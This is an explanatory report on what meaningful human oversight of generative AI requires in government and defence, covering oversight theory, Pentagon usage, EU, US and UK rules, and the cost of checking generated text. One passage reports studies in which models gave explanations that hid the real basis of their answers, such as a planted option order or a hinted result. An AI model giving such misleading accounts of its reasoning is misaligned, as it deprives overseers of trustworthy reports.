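# Human oversight of generative AI in government and defence: what meaningful monitoring requires

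## What is human oversight of generative AI, and where is it needed?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, judge what it produces or does, and can step in to change the result. Governments and armed forces commonly cite it as the safeguard when their staff use generative AI, which produces open-ended text, code, images or plans on request. For example, a ministry may let a system draft letters if an official reads each one before it is sent, and a headquarters may let a system sort incoming reports if an officer makes the decisions. The protection this gives depends on what the official or officer can find out and on what happens when they object.

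### The terms

Most generative AI in government runs on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok are all built on such models. Staff of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use these products through an internal platform, GenAI.mil. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that they use it to write memos, slides and award packages, among other things.

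An agent is a generative AI system that uses software tools to carry out several steps without a person directing each one. A Pentagon team working beside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division made an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the team's leader in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These figures don't measure the agent's accuracy.

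A hallucination is false or invented content that a model presents as fact. For example, a summary of a soldier's medical record might mention an operation the soldier never had. Gemini on GenAI.mil compares its answers with stored Google search results to prevent hallucinations. According to BGR, some service members told reporters that they distrusted this method because the search results could introduce bad data.

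A decision-support system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, had a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, while officers still made the custody decisions. The tool was a scoring algorithm, not generative AI, but a caseworker who reads a chatbot's recommendation has the same role as those officers. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, treats Durham as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of this bias, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. A clearer example would be an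 intelligence analyst who leaves a machine-written unit location in a report even though that morning's imagery, open on the next screen, shows the unit somewhere else.

### Watching, and being able to step in

Monitoring is any measurement of a system after it goes into use, by people or by software. For example, a benefits agency monitors its summarising tool when it counts how often staff correct the summaries. Researchers disagree about whether monitoring is part of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system's operation or effects, and treats performance monitoring as a separate duty that the same person may also have. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring and intervening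 together. Under both definitions, a person who can only watch a system is not overseeing it. The second, wider definition is more practical, because nobody can intervene to correct an error that nobody has noticed.

Officials often describe the person's position in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, as when a caseworker reads and signs every letter. A human on the loop watches the system work and can step in, as when an analyst monitors an agent sorting network alerts and halts it if necessary. A human over the loop sets the limits and reviews overall results, as when a director decides which kinds of letter the system may draft and checks complaints and error rates each month.

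Being in the loop may be the safest of these positions for a caseworker who approves ten letters a day, but one who approves four hundred has only a minute or so for each. Reviewers also can't detect some faults by checking one output at a time. If a summarising tool leaves out evidence of mental illness slightly more often for one group of claimants than for another, they won't be able to tell from any single file. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, in which people correct or stop individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they study behaviour across many cases and then redesign or retrain the system. They add a third layer, compliance oversight, in which staff enforce regulations and contracts.

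### Four conditions, and one benefits file

An overseer can be in or on the loop and still be unable to do the job. Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions a person must meet to avert a risk reliably. The person must have an available action that would avert the risk (causal power), be able to carry it out (self-control), know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), and want to act (fitting intentions). On their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

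Suppose an official must decide whether to continue a disability payment. The file contains 140 pages of medical letters, earnings records and phone call notes. A language model has condensed it to one page, leaving out a hospital letter from March that reports a relapse.

Causal power is the ability to affect the outcome. The official has it if they can correct the page, set it aside, or delay the decision until the hospital replies. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that malfunctions. In the benefits office, a pseudo-option might be a comment box where the official notes that the March letter is missing, while the payment software keeps using the original summary. Managers can also take causal power away. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm, also not generative, to sort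 job seekers into three categories of support. The EDPS reports that advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. This is probably the condition the benefits official is most likely to fail. Nothing in a summary shows what was left out, so someone who reads only the summary has no reason to be suspicious. Linking each sentence to its source would help the official catch an invented operation but not an omitted letter. The official needs the file itself and enough knowledge of the benefit rules to see that a relapse matters.

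Using that access takes time. People who see a machine's output first tend to notice the evidence that fits it, and one remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss is to let overseers form their own judgment before they see the output. An official who reads all 140 pages first has a good chance of catching the omission, but then the summary saves no time. An agency that introduces summaries to save staff hours has to decide how many of those hours to set aside for checking.

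Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, means that a person can choose any course open to them and follow it through, which depends on their attention and state of mind. Their example is someone who supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A benefits official reading the fortieth tidy summary of the afternoon is in much the same state. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure separately, as a threat to knowledge and causal power, because a person with six minutes per file cannot learn enough to object, however alert they are. The EDPS restates self-control as "agency" and means something closer to authority, the freedom to override without fear of consequences. An organisation that adopts the four conditions should check for both self-control and authority, since an alert official may still be afraid to object.

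An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk and weigh other interests sensibly against it. Even an official with no malice can fall short if their appraisal depends on the number of files closed, because time spent opening the original file then counts against them. Australia's Robodebt scheme had this problem, although it did not use generative AI. From 2016 to 2019, it matched tax data against what welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but targets rewarded volume, and according to the EDPS many employees processed them without proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that employers can influence motive through job design, because people who find the work meaningful are more likely to intend to do it well.

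Sterz and colleagues observe that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an official who could neither see the March letter nor change the result is not responsible for the mistake, even if they signed the decision. Overseers seem to sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study built around a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These findings concern perception and don't show whether people with a real choice prevent more crashes.

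Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague so that a factory robot and an admissions tool can call for different standards, but the definition does not specify how much is enough in a given setting, a weakness partly acknowledged in the paper. An official who has the whole file open and still misses the letter had insufficient knowledge, but the agency learns this only afterwards. Giving people access to a file therefore does not show that they have epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The four conditions are better suited to explaining why an arrangement fails, but an agency still needs the results to know that it has failed.

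Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their four conditions because a competent person is more likely to meet them anyway. But competence deserves separate mention for an agency that has to recruit and train overseers, and so does time. In practical terms, meaningful oversight is oversight by a person with the information, competence, time, authority and motive to change the outcome.

### How much there is to oversee

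GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Gemini as its first model. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude is not on the platform because the company wanted contract terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The platform's models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and officials plan to extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks.

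Use has grown so fast that officials' figures now conflict. About 80,000 people in the department used AI before GenAI.mil launched. The Pentagon's technology chief put the platform's users at 1.5 million in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026), and the count was almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 22 September a deputy undersecretary said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Within two days, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from the department's chief AI officer, more than 2 million users in a single week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A platform cannot have more users in a week than it has ever had, so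 one of the figures must be wrong or count something different. The 1.7 million figure matches the July total and may be out of date. By either figure, more than half of the workforce has tried the system.

These numbers don't measure whether anybody checked the output. In June, Rogelberg (2026) noted in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the quality of the work was still an open question. If half a million people each ask for one document or answer a day, no central office can read the results, so whoever typed the request has to check them. That person wants the task finished but is also supposed to doubt the result, which is the kind of role conflict that Sterz and colleagues list as a threat to fitting intentions. The counts cover only defence, but an official in a civil agency who works from a summarised benefits file faces the same conflict.

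### What the human is left to do

The difficulty of the overseer's task varies with what the system has taken over, and "using AI" covers at least four different arrangements.

Editing a draft leaves the person with the most control. Pentagon officials have spoken proudly of using GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A staff officer who knows the programme can rewrite any sentence in such a report before it goes to Congress, but may not think to question a false sentence that reads well.

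A summary or an answer is harder to check, because people ask for one to avoid reading the source. Army recruiters have a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which draws on approved procedures and can tell them which waiver an applicant needs. Senior recruiters and station commanders are the people most likely to notice a wrong answer, and MeriTalk describes reduced demands on them as one of the chatbot's advertised benefits.

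A recommendation may have no source to consult. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. A user asks it which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer appears in none of the underlying documents. Lee was concerned about secrecy, but the example also matters for oversight, because a commander who doubts the answer cannot look it up and has to redo the analysis or trust it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers (the organisations using a system) to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to arrange oversight accordingly.

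Supervising actions gives the person the least time. US Army Cyber Command is assigning AI agents to operate, defend and attack networks, and its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, says that all of this work currently has a human in the loop. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he also describes agent teams that check in daily with human teams, who can review the work and retrain the agents if necessary. A daily review comes too late to stop a command that an agent ran overnight, whereas a person approving each action could have blocked it. Eubank does not make clear which tasks get which safeguard.

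## What do laws and policies ask of the overseer?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgment, exempts cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the agents that US Army Cyber Command is deploying. When Lt. Gen. Eubank says that a human is in the loop, he is describing his command's practice, which the directive would not stop him from changing. Gaps like this are common because most rules on human oversight apply only to certain uses. Whether an official has to check a chatbot's work often depends on how someone has classified the tool.

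### Civil government

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the most detailed list of what an overseer must be able to do. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The main duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and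 support.

Neither article mentions time or motive. An agency could train its officials, give them an override button and still allow them only six minutes per file, although a court might decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that pace. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which is not generative AI. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

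The Act exempts a system that an army uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever built it. If the army lends the same system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act covers that use.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, so the earlier one applies to benefits systems. Until then, a benefits agency can follow Article 14 voluntarily, but nobody can enforce it. EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, still applies.

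In the United States, civil agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies but not the states, which run many benefit programmes, and it excludes national security systems. Its stricter requirements cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. These requirements can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision.

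For these uses, an agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely impact, monitor it afterwards and train the people who operate it. It must also provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable, and give affected people access to human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless it grants itself a documented waiver. The memorandum is much less specific than Article 14 about what the overseer must be able to do, and each agency decides what "suitable" means. But testing, monitoring and appeals may catch errors that the overseer misses.

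The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) is guidance for civil servants, and one of its ten principles is meaningful human control at the right stages. It asks teams to ensure that a person validates any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. "Influenced" is a lower threshold than the American memorandum's "a principal basis", so the Playbook covers more uses, but it has no legal force of its own. The principle also says that nobody can check every reply from a chatbot that answers the public in real time. For those tools it recommends thorough testing before launch, regular checks on the live service and feedback from users. These measures amount to human-over-the-loop oversight.

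### Defence

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) binds the armed forces and the rest of the department. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used.

The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, although this phrase is easily read that way. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some of these are "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the definition also includes weapons without that feature. The human judgment may therefore come earlier, when a commander decides to activate a weapon in a particular area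 for a particular period. If the weapon can't finish within those limits, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

The directive is more specific about the conditions for judgment. The interface must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have had the right training. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against incoming attacks are exempt from these reviews. The deputy secretary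 can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not define "appropriate." A reasonable argument for leaving the term open is that a ship under attack by dozens of missiles can't wait for an officer to approve each interception, while a drone searching a town for a vehicle probably can. But without a definition, an inspector has no fixed standard for finding that a unit has exercised too little judgment.

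The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the ordinary use of GenAI.mil, such as preparing award packages and intelligence summaries.

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators that the directive needed updating. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, asking what would protect service members and allies if the new version compressed testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. A summary from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) lists some of his six questions, including how the update would prevent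 friendly fire and whether allies had been briefed.

The deadline was 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the one to use, though an unpublished revision is possible.

The same memorandum may matter more for chatbots than for weapons. It ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, which should resemble civil rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". It also rescinded a Biden-era memorandum and the associated guidance, which had set minimum risk practices for high-impact AI in national security. Agencies must ensure that their AI is controllable, which the White House defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take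 corrective action. That is close to the definition of oversight used here, but the memorandum does not describe what an individual overseer needs. Responsibility stays with commanders and agency heads. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, examines an arrangement that puts accountability inside the military chain of command instead of with external regulators.

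A newer Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, deals directly with generated output. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input. Developers must review the code for security flaws, logical errors and subtle bugs before they add it to a codebase, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical for security or safety. The development team remains fully accountable for the result. Directive 3000.09 has no comparable instruction for an analyst who pastes a generated paragraph into an assessment.

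Britain took a broader approach. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive that all ministry staff must apply to AI, from early research to disposal. It covers weapons, language models used in human resources, and decision-support tools that develop courses of action or plan logistics. It excludes office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the risk from the resulting material is low. Someone has to judge that risk first, and a summary that looks routine can later be used in a serious decision.

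The directive recognises that believable but wrong output from generative AI may mislead people into poor decisions, and several of its requirements address this. Documents and images must state that AI helped to produce them. Where a system gives an operator "advice", staff should identify alternative sources of information and their origins to understand how much influence the AI may have. The risk analysis should then include that influence and its consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires clear human responsibility and defined means of human control, and describes its aim as "meaningful human control exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". "Context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate". Units can also tailor requirements they can't meet if they assess and manage the additional risk.

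### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

A US defence secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. Some senators want to remove that freedom through the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9. It would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what the phrase requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human operators to supervise them and include ways to intervene or terminate. They would also need fail-safes that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data for controllers, and records of target selection data and logic. The text would make the existing senior review a legal requirement and create a repository of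 failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

This seems stricter than the directive, which treats operator supervision as a feature of some autonomous weapons. It still does not require approval for each engagement, and the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to establish that covered systems work as anticipated, but the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

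O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit the provision to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. But the Arms Control Association traces most of the language to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial portions from a bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the amendment would effectively override the revision that President Trump ordered, which probably overstates its effect. The department could still revise its directive as long as the new version complied with the statute, and a word like "appropriate" would give it wide discretion. Kelly voted against the whole bill, citing its $1.15 trillion price and a lack of transparency over the war with Iran.

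The House bill puts more emphasis on learning from problems. It would establish an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme, which MeriTalk describes as a way to identify, track, analyse and fix problems from development to daily operation. The programme covers AI systems across the department, so it could include an office chatbot as well as a drone. The Senate's repository may be narrower, because it sits among provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI. Both schemes depend on somebody noticing the problem first. If a summary leaves out a key report and nobody compares the two, the omission will not be reported.

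MeriTalk's summaries of the House bill mention no counterpart to the Senate's list of what operators must be able to do, but the bill is very long and the summaries may omit one. Both chambers also want faster adoption. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee's version included a framework for quickly putting new models onto the department's platforms. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate version would direct the department to set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents.

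The bill was apparently still unfinished in early December 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July with 50 votes for and 46 against, after Democrats objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the level of spending. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add protections to the bill. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo of 30 November about a proposed new command for drones and robots. According to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate his existing authorities if Congress did not legislate. That passage is about the command, not oversight, but it suggests that officials were not counting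 on new legislation. Neither the Senate's list nor the House's reporting programme binds anyone until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

### A benefits summary and a ranked list of reports

Two examples show where these rules apply. In one, a one-page summary of the disability file left out a hospital letter from March. In the other, a language model ranks 300 overnight intelligence reports for an analyst who has time to read 20.

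| Rule | Summary of a benefits file | Ranking of intelligence reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Disputable, and not before December 2027 | Exempt if the use is exclusively for defence or national security |
| OMB M-25-21 | Covered if the summary is a principal basis for a federal decision | National security systems excluded |
| UK AI Playbook | Covered, as guidance | Defence has its own directive |
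| US Directive 3000.09 | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| UK JSP 936 | Not covered | Covered, as decision support |

The doubt about the AI Act comes from Article 6, which exempts a system from the high-risk category if it performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. A supplier could argue that summarising a file is preparatory, and a claimant could answer that the missing letter changed the outcome and that the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Both arguments are plausible, but the supplier has to classify the tool before anyone knows what a particular summary will leave out. Classification is harder still if a caseworker pastes the file into a general chatbot. An organisation that gives such a system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, probably without realising it.

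Under M-25-21, the same summarisation software could count as high-impact in one office and not in another, depending on how officials use it. The memorandum presumes that AI uses in decisions about federal benefits are high-impact, but an official who reads all 140 pages of a file can fairly call the software's summary an aid. If a colleague reads only the summary, it is the principal basis of the decision. The agency may not know which practice is more common.

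Even where these civil rules apply, none expressly requires the official to open the original file. The most useful protection in this case may be the appeal, because the claimant knows about the relapse and can ask why the decision does not account for it. But an appeal helps only after the payment has stopped, and only if the claimant is well enough to make one.

The United States has fewer safeguards for the ranking tool. Directive 3000.09 mentions software that prioritises potential targets, but only as a function of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Adopting that proposal would close part of the gap, but a tool that sorts documents might still fall outside it, even if the report it ranks 250th contains the only warning that civilians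 have moved into a building.

JSP 936 deals with this case best. A briefing based on the ranking would have to disclose that AI helped to produce it, so a commander would at least know to ask about the AI's role. Under the policy, staff should also identify alternative sources, which here would include the 280 reports that the analyst did not read. Identifying those reports is easy, but sampling them takes time, and the paragraph on alternative sources doesn't allocate time for it.

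### Can people do what the rules assume?

Applying oversight rules more widely would help only if people can do the oversight the rules require. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that they can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

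Green objects that an agency can get around the first approach by having a person rubber-stamp each output. The other two assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and override it in the right cases, but the research he reviews suggests that they often cannot. He also argues that the policies give agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed tools, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors to the front-line officials who were supposed to catch them.

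This is a serious problem for Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias and seems to assume that awareness is enough to resist it. Green's argument may apply less well to generative AI, because the evidence comes mainly from predictive tools such as risk scores. Nobody can check a risk score against an outcome that hasn't happened yet, whereas a caseworker can check a generated summary against the file, though they may not do so in practice.

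There is still a good case for keeping the human oversight requirement. Abolishing it would not improve any system, and would make full automation easier where a reviewer now catches at least some mistakes. Oversight rules also have benefits that don't depend on a reviewer's vigilance. They oblige suppliers to build in ways to stop or override a system, and the Senate text would add records that investigators could use after a failure. Naming an official also gives the claimant someone who can reopen the case.

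The better response to Green is to require evidence that human oversight works. Directive 3000.09 already does this to some extent by requiring officials to verify, before a system is fielded, that its interface and training have been demonstrated to allow human judgment. Article 14 has no equally explicit requirement for a trial with real caseworkers. Green proposes something similar. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical support for its planned form of oversight, and the public would then review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

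## Why is generated text hard to check?

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a generated summary is harder to check than a risk score, even though an official can compare the summary with the file. Their preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, is about policing, but they expect the same problem in other public services.

### From a score to an analysis

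Relins and Birks, of the University of Leeds, begin with narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task, such as matching two faces or estimating whether a suspect will reoffend. Its developers must define a correct answer before they can train it, so they can also measure its error rate. Its output is short. A custody officer who sees "high risk" on a screen can decide whether the score makes sense without repeating the calculation, by adding context that the tool lacked, for example that the suspect has just moved back in with his parents.

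General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind GenAI.mil, attempt any task that someone can describe in ordinary language. When such a model summarises a case file, it does the reading and weighing that an officer would otherwise have done. To find a mistake in the summary, a reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out from the file. A reviewer who already knows it had little need for the summary, while working it out means doing the job by hand. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful review.

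### Accuracy, bias and explanations

An error rate requires an agreed standard of what counts as an error. A reoffending prediction has one, since the person either reoffends or does not, but a case summary doesn't. Every sentence in a summary may be true while the whole misleads, because the model left out a witness or gave a minor quarrel three paragraphs. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a UK workshop where participants had similar trouble with interview transcripts. One pointed out that even with 95% accuracy, which sounds good, the other 5% could contain a confession.

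Bias is also harder to measure in prose. With a risk score, an agency can compare error rates between ethnic groups. In a written assessment, the model may call one man "aggressive" and another "distressed" for the same behaviour. Someone has to read many outputs closely to see that pattern, and it may change with the next version of the model. An agency can test for some of this bias by submitting the same file twice with only the person's ethnicity changed, but someone still has to compare the two texts.

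Asking a model for its reasons may not spare an official this reading, because the reasons it gives may not match how it reached its answer. Models often give them as a "chain of thought", a step-by-step account that comes before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reordered multiple-choice options to bias models' answers. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option, but their explanations never mentioned the order. In another case, a model given the answer 4 as a hint worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to 4. A third model miscalculated one side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change.

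*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found mismatches between explanations and behaviour in a reasoning model without planting any cue, so the problem isn't limited to artificial hints or to old models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the frequency of these mismatches depends on the model and the task, so an agency can't assume that a good result elsewhere applies to its own use.

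The stated reasons can still be useful as a list of claims to check. Suppose a model recommends stopping a disability payment, and the stated reason is that the claimant had unreported earnings in May. The official can check the record, and if it confirms the earnings, those earnings may justify the decision. But the record won't show whether the model based its recommendation on the earnings or on something else in the file.

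### Routine text in serious decisions

Agencies often reserve close checking for high-stakes uses, but Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can reliably identify those uses in advance. A summary of an incident report may seem routine, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child's safety.

Officers rely on police reports when they testify months or years later, and investigators study them in misconduct cases, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out. Ferguson's *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) adds that a report is often the only official record of an incident and can affect pretrial detention and plea bargains. An error can also persist when one officer hands a case to another, and senior officers in one English force repeated false output from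 Microsoft's Copilot to members of parliament, according to the University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (2026).

An agency could check every text closely instead of predicting which ones will matter, but it would then lose much of the time it hoped to save.

### What checking does to the time saved

The time saved on a task is the time it takes by hand minus the time spent on prompting and checking. Suppose a report takes an official 60 minutes to write by hand, and prompting a model for a draft takes 5. The official saves 10 minutes if checking the draft takes 45 minutes and 50 if it takes 5, but the larger saving may be due only to less checking.

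In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) counts both the minutes a tool saves and the errors left in the finished work. Dividing the minutes saved by the number of extra errors gives the break-even time per error. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

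The same method can compare the 45-minute check with the 5-minute one. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where V is the minutes spent checking and κ is the average time needed to find the error. Suppose κ is 15 minutes and one draft in five contains an error. The 45-minute check then finds 95% of the errors and leaves about 1 faulty report in every hundred, while the 5-minute check finds 28% and leaves about 14. The shorter check saves another 40 minutes per report, but it is worthwhile only if each extra faulty report takes less than about five hours to correct. (This ignores the time spent correcting the errors that each check finds.) A wrong room number in a meeting note takes far less time than that to correct. A wrongly stopped disability payment probably takes more once there is an appeal, and much of the burden falls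 on the claimant.

A more accurate model reduces the need for checking, but an agency needs evidence of that accuracy before it can stop checking. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with if it is missed. Checking is worthwhile until fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model had reached that error rate, an agency would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

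Measured savings are often smaller than the speed of drafting suggests. *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, found that savings shrank after counting the time to review and redo work. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times the speed of an unaided expert. The *GDPval* estimate, which also includes the time to redo failed work, was only 1.12 to 1.39 times the expert's speed.

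Police trials have been less encouraging. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in a US police department, found that AI drafting did not speed up report writing. According to Techdirt, officers spent much of their time removing irrelevant detail, correcting mistakes and adding missing facts. Police in Hertfordshire, England, tried a tool that drafts witness statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that extra quality checks offset some of the gains. Ian Adams, quoted by the ACLU, says the evaluation showed an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident. These were early products, and the Hertfordshire developers have since completely revised theirs, so newer tools may do better.

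### What a quick check misses

Someone who reads a draft for five minutes will probably notice a garbled name, two paragraphs that contradict each other, or a claim they know to be false. They may miss a plausible but incorrect date, or a remark attributed to the wrong witness, because neither looks wrong on the page. An omission, such as the missing hospital letter, is even harder to notice. Lijo's formula assumes that the reviewer is searching where the error can be found, but these errors are hard to find in the draft alone, so spending more time on it does little to help.

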